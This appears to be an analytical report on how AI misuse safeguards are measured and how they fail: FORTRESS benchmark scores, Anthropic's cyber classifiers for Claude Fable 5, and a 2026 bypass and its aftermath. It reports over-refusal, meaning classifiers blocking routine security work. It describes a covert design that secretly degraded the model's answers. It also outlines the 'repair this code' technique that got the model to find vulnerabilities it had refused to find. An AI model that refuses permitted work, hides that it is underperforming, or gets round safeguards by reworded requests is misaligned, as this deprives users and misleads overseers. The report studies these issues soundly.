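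For each adversarial prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific kinds of harmful help. Three language models judge the answer, and the majority decides each question. If three of five questions get a "yes", the answer scores 60. The tested model's risk score is its average over all prompts. The automated panel agreed with human judges about 89% of the time.

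People wrote the FORTRESS questions, so the questions don't depend on one model's knowledge as Anthropic's rubrics do. But Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators lack the specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. With both the FORTRESS and Anthropic rubrics, a response can get credit for incorrect details.

The over-refusal score is the percentage of the 500 harmless prompts that a model refuses. Lower is better on both scores.

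| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

The 26 models had an average risk score of 42.35. Models that refused more harmless prompts tended to have lower risk scores, but the tradeoff varied a lot between models. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score less than eight points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's while refusing about a quarter as many harmless prompts. The risk score would be 89 for an attacker who could pick the most helpful model for each prompt. So one developer's strong safeguards do little to prevent misuse if another model of similar ability is easy to misuse.

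A risk score of 20 could mean that a model fully answers a fifth of the prompts or gives a small part of the answer to all of them. Full answers would probably be more useful to an attacker.

FORTRESS also covers only two cells of the grid, because its harmful prompts are adversarial and its harmless ones are mostly plain. It has no plain versions of the harmful requests, so when a model gives a risky answer, readers can't tell whether robustness or coverage failed. A model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak would also do well on both scores, even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To rule that out, Scale AI would need to put the harmless requests in the same disguises.

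### FORTRESS scores for newer models

Scale AI's online *Fortress* ranking now includes models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, tested without extended reasoning, has a risk score of 20.52, and Meta's Muse Spark has 20.22, each with a margin of about three points. Both are well below the 2025 average, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored lower still, at 12.96. In October 2026, Scale Labs, the company's evaluation site, listed 5.78 as the lowest risk score.

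It's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to new attacks. The red-teamers devised the prompts against models from early 2025, and developers have had over a year to study the public ones. Scale AI also keeps a private set of about 500 prompts and features a model only the first time its developer encounters those prompts. Its table of over-refusal scores covers only the older models, so the newer ones may have lower risk scores partly because they refuse more harmless requests.

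### What public tests leave out

Public tests rarely examine the classifiers that the largest AI companies run in production. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers because outsiders couldn't access them, and the 2026 retest left them out because Anthropic doesn't offer them as a separate product. A test of a complete model through its public interface may include such a classifier, but the result doesn't show whether the classifier or the model's own training stopped a request, which a developer would need to know to fix a failure.

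Outside groups have begun to test production safeguards more directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of robustness in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models, at an estimated cost of under $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol within the limits of its search. SecureBio's BioTIER, which uses its own biology requests, is closer to an outside test of coverage.

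Public question sets also leave out the most hazardous material. FORTRESS uses only unclassified information, and just 30 of its 500 public adversarial prompts concern biology. The French team chose openly harmful requests for its top level of harm and still withheld most of its dataset to prevent misuse. WMDP and VCT, which Anthropic used in 2025, also omit the most hazardous material.

This probably makes coverage look better than it is, because openly harmful requests are easier to recognise than technical questions that look like ordinary research. A more hazardous test would have to stay private, and its users would have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

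Knight and colleagues also excluded offensive cyber operations from FORTRESS, partly because it was hard to set an objective threshold for risk and to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. Developers who run cyber classifiers still have to separate the two.

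## Which hacking requests Claude Fable 5 blocks

In early July 2026, about three weeks after it first released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explained how it separates harmful hacking from legitimate security work. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners who defend important software. The two differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

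A user loses a lot through this switch when writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but little when reproducing known flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives results without safeguards. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials at writing exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. On reproducing known flaws from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

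### The four categories

Anthropic sorts security tasks mainly by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the possible harm is very high |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate | Security professionals do this every day, but it imitates an attack |
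| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction | Use tends towards defence |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to a break-in | Allow | Little or no chance of abuse |

The prohibited category includes some routine defensive work. For example, security teams practise evading their own antivirus software and copy data out of their own networks to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic prohibits both because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks. It publishes no figures to support these judgements, and it expects to add items to the category and remove others over time.

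Anthropic blocks high-risk requests even when the work is legitimate, because the request often isn't enough to tell whether it is. A penetration tester with a signed contract and an intruder may ask for the same thing, and the intruder can also claim to have a contract. OpenAI, by contrast, had allowed high-risk work by default with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Sometimes the classifier has to judge a request by what the user wants done with the malicious code. Taking malware apart to understand it is benign, while debugging or improving it is prohibited, and both conversations may start with a user pasting in the code.

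Anthropic also lists related activities that these classifiers aren't meant to catch:

- fraud and scams, including social engineering (manipulating people) without malware or another cyber element
- modifying games and cheating in them
- solving captchas, scraping websites, evading bot detection and automating purchases
- general financial or cryptocurrency crime, including stealing from digital wallets.

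Other classifiers block some of these out-of-scope requests, and Anthropic doesn't consider some of the others harmful, but it doesn't specify which requests fall into each group. Whether a request is in scope depends more on the attack's method than on the damage it does. An email that tricks an employee into installing malware is prohibited, but one that tricks them into sending money to a criminal is out of scope, even if it costs the company more. A high block rate on the cyber categories therefore doesn't measure protection against fraud.

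The classifiers seem to catch plain requests for the clearest kinds of offensive work. Anthropic emphasized long agentic tasks when training them because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But the flag came after an average of 27 turns, so an attacker could get some useful work from the model before the block.

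ExploitBench provides little evidence about the borderline cases. ALICE, an outside firm, tested very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. It couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks, but it found that the classifiers blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

### Vulnerabilities that other models can't find

Anthropic classes finding a vulnerability as low-risk dual use if other models or tools can already find it. If other widely available models can't easily find it, the work counts as "high-uplift vulnerability finding", a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block.

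Anthropic reasons that defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, because defenders learn what to fix. Anthropic would like Fable 5 to help fix flaws that many models can find, since attackers can find those without it. But if only Fable 5 can find a flaw, its answer gives an attacker something they couldn't have got elsewhere. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation as well.

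This distinction is sensible in principle, but it's hard to see how a classifier could apply it directly. Suppose a user pastes in a program and asks for a list of its security flaws. The user doesn't know whether the program contains an easy flaw, a very obscure one or none at all, and a classifier can't determine this from the request alone. A classifier that also processes the answer can identify which flaw the model found, but would still have to estimate whether another model would have found it.

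That is an empirical question. Anthropic answered it for the flaws in a bypass reported in June by running other models on them, but it could hardly do that for every request. Anthropic also describes its target as very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top security experts can identify. This second definition is probably easier to turn into training examples, but it sets a different boundary. If a freely available model becomes able to find expert-level flaws, those flaws still meet the second definition but no longer meet the first.

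What the first definition covers also changes with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it just before then, so a model that did would have given an attacker help that no other tool could give. A model that finds it today adds nothing, even if the request and answer are identical, because every scanner detects it.

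Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 can find 100 flaws in a large program and other available models can find 60 of them. The other 40 are high-uplift, and a classifier that blocks exactly those 40 makes no mistakes. A year later, other models can find 90. If nobody retrains the classifier, it still blocks 40, but 30 of those blocks are now errors under Anthropic's definition. Evaluators therefore need to date any recall or false positive figure for this category and keep relabelling the test set.

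The size of the category in June 2026 is uncertain. In one of Anthropic's tests, models without safeguards searched for flaws at about 830 entry points in open-source software. Mythos 5 caused a memory-safety crash or something more serious at 80.0% of them, and Opus 4.8 did at 61.5%. So Mythos 5 succeeded where Opus 4.8 failed on at least 18.5% of the entry points. Another company's model may have been able to find some of those flaws, and turning a crash into a usable attack often takes much more work.

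*Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes a Prague company that replicated Anthropic's few verifiable cyber capabilities with a much smaller and cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, the software that directs a model and gives it tools. If harnesses count as widely available, the high-uplift category is smaller than a comparison of models alone would suggest. The category may also shrink quickly. According to The Record, more than 100 security professionals told the US government in an open letter that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best American ones.

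If several companies use a moving baseline, each can allow whatever its competitors' models already do and be right that its own model adds little. But once one company allows a new capability, the others have a reason to follow, and the total help available to attackers grows. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 weapons report by comparing its model with the tools of 2023. With a fixed baseline in cybersecurity, however, Fable 5 would keep refusing defenders help that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

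### The safety margin

The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin mostly blocks low-risk dual-use requests, but it also blocks some benign work.

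A hypothetical example illustrates the downside of a larger margin. Suppose users send 10,000 requests about security, 100 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two blocking thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 198 |
| Lower | 98 | 990 |

Lowering the threshold stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 792 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *H* be the extra harm done if Fable 5 answers a harmful request instead of Opus 4.8, and let *C* be the cost to a legitimate user of being blocked. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it is better when

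*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *C*, the developer should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If *H* is 99 times *C*, it should block anything above 1%.

This helps explain why a larger margin made sense for Fable 5. The model is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, so *H* is higher than for earlier releases. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 keeps *C* fairly low, at least in Anthropic's apps. Developers who use the model through its programming interface don't get this fallback unless they set it up, so *C* is higher for them.

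The same calculation is also an argument against part of the margin. If Opus 4.8 would help an attacker just as much with a task, *H* is close to zero and the block achieves almost nothing, but it still interrupts the user and leaves them with a weaker model for the rest of the job.

Anthropic itself puts more weight on timing. It wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available, and it knew the false positives would frustrate people. It says in the system card that it prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and left improvements in precision for later. For biology queries, it went further and blocked almost all of them at launch. A more accurate classifier could both catch more harmful requests and block fewer legitimate ones, but building one takes longer than lowering a threshold.

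The margin also buffers against jailbreaks, since an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic used this argument to play down the bypass reported in June.

### Complaints from security researchers

Security professionals began complaining within a day of the launch. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security research group, X-Force, said Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher said that asking for a code review was enough to trigger a block. TechCrunch also quoted someone at an AI security startup who thought it was better to start with safeguards that are too strict and relax them over time.

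Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his early, informal tests Fable 5 sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list classes incident response as benign. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be detecting the subject of security without distinguishing benign from malicious uses. Lee's results are consistent with the system card, in which Anthropic describes the new classifiers as triggering on "topics related to cybersecurity". Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

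Anthropic had expected this. At launch, it described the safeguards as stricter than would be ideal and promised to reduce false positives. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data involved no switch to Opus. That is reassuring for most users but not for security professionals. If 3% of sessions involved security work, Fable 5 could have switched every one of them to Opus and the figure would still be true. The useful figure would be the share of legitimate security sessions that the classifiers interrupted.

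The complaints continued after Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a further classifier, which it admitted would flag more routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations would never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight and foreign models.

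Moussouris's argument is strongest for tasks that other models do equally well, because blocking Fable 5 then barely slows an attacker. It is weaker for exploit writing, where the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 was about tenfold. She would presumably reply that defenders need those abilities too, and she's right that stopping a model from looking for a flaw doesn't remove the flaw.

### Verified access

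At launch, Anthropic also directed security professionals with legitimate dual-use work to its Cyber Verification Program. The program relaxed the safeguards on Opus 4.8, so verified penetration testers got fewer blocks but were using a weaker model than Fable 5.

In October 2026 Anthropic extended the programme to newer models, including Mythos 5.1, and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

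| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, normally up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, normally up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transfers between banks |

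Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. It forbids some uses in every tier, such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. These examples don't include malware development or defence evasion, which are both on the July list of prohibited uses. Authorised red teams may need to do some of each.

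This largely answers Moussouris, since an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. It also provides some of the context the classifier lacks, because Anthropic can check a tester's employer and certifications, though not the claims in a prompt. It still has to trust that the tester has permission for each job.

Anthropic warns users approved through verification that the classifiers may still block work their tier allows. In October, it said that other users could have its generally available models look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. In July, it had listed malware reverse engineering as benign for Fable 5. By October, either Anthropic had changed what it meant to block, or the classifiers were still catching work it meant to allow.

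### Restricting help with building AI models

Fable 5's classifiers also cover requests unrelated to weapons or attacks. One classifier targets distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities. Another targets help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train very large language models or designing specialised chips for them.

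At first, Anthropic hid the second restriction from users. According to the original system card, part of which appears in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively. Anthropic would do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

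Researchers objected to the covert limits within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called them "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI describes a more practical worry, that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly. Someone who tested Fable 5 on a restricted task would have mistaken a weak answer for the limit of the model's ability.

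Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the restriction visible, so a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A user who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expect very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

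The dispute about scope lasted longer than the one about secrecy, which ended quickly. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. This is a safety argument, but the "threat actor" is a competitor, and the restriction also protects Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz thought the company had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some were competitive. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

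Even if Anthropic built a classifier that caught every request about training large models, its effect on safety would depend on whether Anthropic is right about its competitors, which testing the classifier cannot show. Figures for this restriction should therefore be reported separately from those for malware or exploits, where there is much wider agreement about the harm.

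## The June 2026 dispute over a bypass of Claude Fable 5

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release. Amazon researchers had got the model to find security flaws in code after it refused a more direct request. Whether this was a serious failure depends on whether Anthropic's classifiers were meant to prevent that kind of help or had blocked it only as part of their safety margin.

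### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

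Anthropic defined a jailbreak narrowly, as both getting past the core safeguards and obtaining meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. A broader definition also includes getting past the model's refusal training to obtain content Anthropic wanted to withhold. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the restriction within days but did not discuss what they got from it.

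Amazon's report had much larger consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On the evening of 11 June, it called administration officials to share its findings. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review the findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

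On 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had been given 90 minutes and no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter applied to any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

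The two sides disagree about what happened that day. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

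The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the bypass. If Semafor is right, the order is weaker evidence of how serious officials thought the bypass was.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

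### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon's report isn't public, but Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability-management specialist who later criticised the restored model's safeguards, read it at Anthropic's request. Her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the fullest description of it.

The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security issues. Some of it was open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers asked the models to repair the code instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

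Anthropic also says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since one way to check a repair is to run the attack it is supposed to stop.

Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so attackers could also use the repair process to look for weaknesses.

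### A failure of robustness, coverage or neither

The Trump administration treated the bypass as a robustness failure. Sacks said it had gotten past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If so, the workaround allowed many of the tasks that Anthropic most wanted to block.

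There is also a more modest argument for a robustness failure. Fable 5 blocked a plain request, then gave much of the same help when the researchers reworded it. The model also wrote at least one demonstration of an exploit, and Anthropic's July list of uses puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should block.

The bypass could instead be a coverage failure. Programmers ask models to repair code every day, and Anthropic treats debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. If a request to repair unfamiliar code can give an attacker dangerous information, Anthropic may have left something harmful out of scope, in which case the classifier worked as designed. Kahn's point supports this reading. Moussouris agrees that the requests worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, but she doesn't think they should have been in scope.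 She considers finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

Anthropic's own reading is that the bypass reached only the safety margin. In its 30 June post, Anthropic distinguishes three types of jailbreak by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request is within the safety margin and very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic says such a jailbreak may sometimes reach ambiguous requests too.
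- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers this low to moderate in severity because the attacker can't do much else with it.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, and said that nobody had found a universal one. *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive*, a blog post by cozypet, reports that Anthropic had said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one.

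If Anthropic is right, the classifier failed to block something it had been set to block, but the failure exposed nothing Anthropic needed to withhold. That counts as a robustness failure only if the safety margin is considered "in scope".

The safety margin also makes it misleading to compare models by counting their jailbreaks. Anthropic says other public models can find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. Getting Fable 5 to find them counts as a jailbreak only because it refuses the plain request. A government that acted on every bypass, however harmless, would give developers a reason to shrink their safety margins.

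### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic supported its reading by testing other models. It found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could get a model to do. The researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, presumably so that they could tell whether the models found them. The models' training data may also have included information about the known ones. Such a test can show that a model will help, but not how difficult a flaw the model could find in code nobody has examined.

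The difference matters because, as the open-source test in the previous section showed, Fable 5's underlying model can find flaws that Opus 4.8 misses. If a request for repairs also gets Fable 5 to find flaws like those, the technique gives users access to what Anthropic calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which is in scope. Anthropic says the reported technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this doesn't establish that the technique couldn't expose them.

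The administration seems to have been more worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards than about these particular answers. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, weaker models' ability to find the same flaws isn't reassuring, because the bypass might also work for tasks those models can't do.

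Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter's claim that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This claim is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but it is more plausible for the simple code reviews in Amazon's report. Willison (2026) agreed with Moussouris that security flaws are the most important kind of bug for a coding model to fix.

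These experts know a great deal about security but had little direct evidence about this bypass. Moussouris wrote in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that others who signed the letter hadn't. She is well qualified to assess it, having helped renegotiate international export controls on intrusion software, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Techzine also thought the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the details.

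The evidence therefore best supports Anthropic's reading of the answers in Amazon's report, though that reading is less certain for the exploit demonstration. The published evidence doesn't rule out a more serious robustness failure for the technique in general.

### The evidence that is missing

Four kinds of evidence would help decide between the readings.

| Evidence | What it could show | What is public |
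|---|---|---|
| Results of using the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't | Whether the technique unlocks high-uplift work or only tasks in the safety margin | Anthropic's posts describe no such test |
| Amazon's results for Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on the same code | Whether Fable 5 performed like Mythos after the bypass, or no better than Opus | Moussouris names the models but gives no scores |
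| The scope rules that Anthropic used at launch | Whether Anthropic had meant to block these repairs and test scripts | A detailed list from July, after the dispute |
| The NSA's review and the other companies' findings | Whether anyone unlocked more than Amazon's examples suggest | Officials' general claims, as reported in the press |

Results on harder flaws would be the most useful because they would test the technique directly, but they wouldn't be enough to distinguish a coverage failure from a robustness failure. If Fable 5 found a dangerous flaw while repairing code, someone would also have to check whether Anthropic's rules required the classifier to block that result.

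The government says it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) performs this kind of assessment. He also said the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

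In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic inferred that the order was based on a report it had reviewed. If officials had also seen something more serious, Anthropic's tests on the examples in that report wouldn't cover it.

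### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but worked with the government to train a new classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too general to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures robustness to one known technique. Anthropic's post doesn't include the number of attempts or how much their wording varied. An attacker who knows that a request for repairs once worked can try other ordinary programming tasks that require the model to notice a flaw, and the figure doesn't measure how often those would succeed.

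Anthropic's evidence also suggests that the new block does little to stop attackers from finding the kind of flaws in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker looking for an easy flaw can probably still get help. The block would matter more if the technique could also unlock harder work, since Opus 4.8 couldn't do all of that.

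Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but its post doesn't give a figure. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and in July she wrote that this had happened. The increase in false positives supports her claim, but without a rate it's unclear how much defensive work the fix disrupts.

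Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This could be important outside support, but it comes from Anthropic's announcement, which includes no test results. If the description is accurate, it applies even to the safeguards in place when CAISI's own department restricted the model. The two judgements are compatible, since officials could consider a safeguard very strong and still think the remaining risk was too high.

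### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued in June that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed an AI counterpart to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which serves a similar purpose in software security.

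In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score | Main connection |
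|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | Scope |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks | Both |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try | Robustness |
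| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | Robustness |

Capability gain depends on scope because Anthropic uses nearly the same comparison to decide which kinds of vulnerability finding Fable 5 should block. Ease of weaponization and discoverability, like red-teaming hours, concern how much work an attacker has to do. Breadth depends partly on robustness, since a technique that works on many tasks gets past more of the safeguard. But reviewers also need a list of offensive tasks to test, and the score won't reflect any task missing from that list.

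Reviewers score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, even though the technique was easy to use and became public within days. On the administration's account, in which the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the capability gain and breadth would both be high. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have focused it on what the technique could add to an attacker's existing tools.

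The zero-gain rule formalises the defence that Anthropic used in June, so the company has an interest in others accepting it. The rule is still reasonable, because a trick that gives attackers only what a free scanner provides doesn't make them more dangerous. But the other three scores count only when the capability gain is above zero, so a technique with a small gain could receive a much higher level if it were also broad, easy and public.

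### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the logging-software flaw from the previous section. If a jailbreak had let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been above zero, and reviewers would have gone on to the other axes.

Suppose the technique finds only Log4Shell, took a researcher months to develop, and is known only to the researcher and the developer. Its breadth and discoverability scores are both zero, which keeps the total down. Reviewers could still raise the level because the output is a critical flaw in software that organisations worldwide use. The draft gives a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability as an example of an output that justifies raising it.

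If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, so reviewers assign CJS-0 even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

The rating is right for Log4Shell, but the technique might also find a similar, unknown flaw. If reviewers scored only the flaw in the demonstration, they could dismiss a technique that was dangerous against other targets. Such mistakes could be common, because researchers have good reasons to demonstrate jailbreaks on old flaws, including safety and being able to check the answer. Scoring capability gain properly would require testing the technique on harder problems, as with the Amazon bypass.

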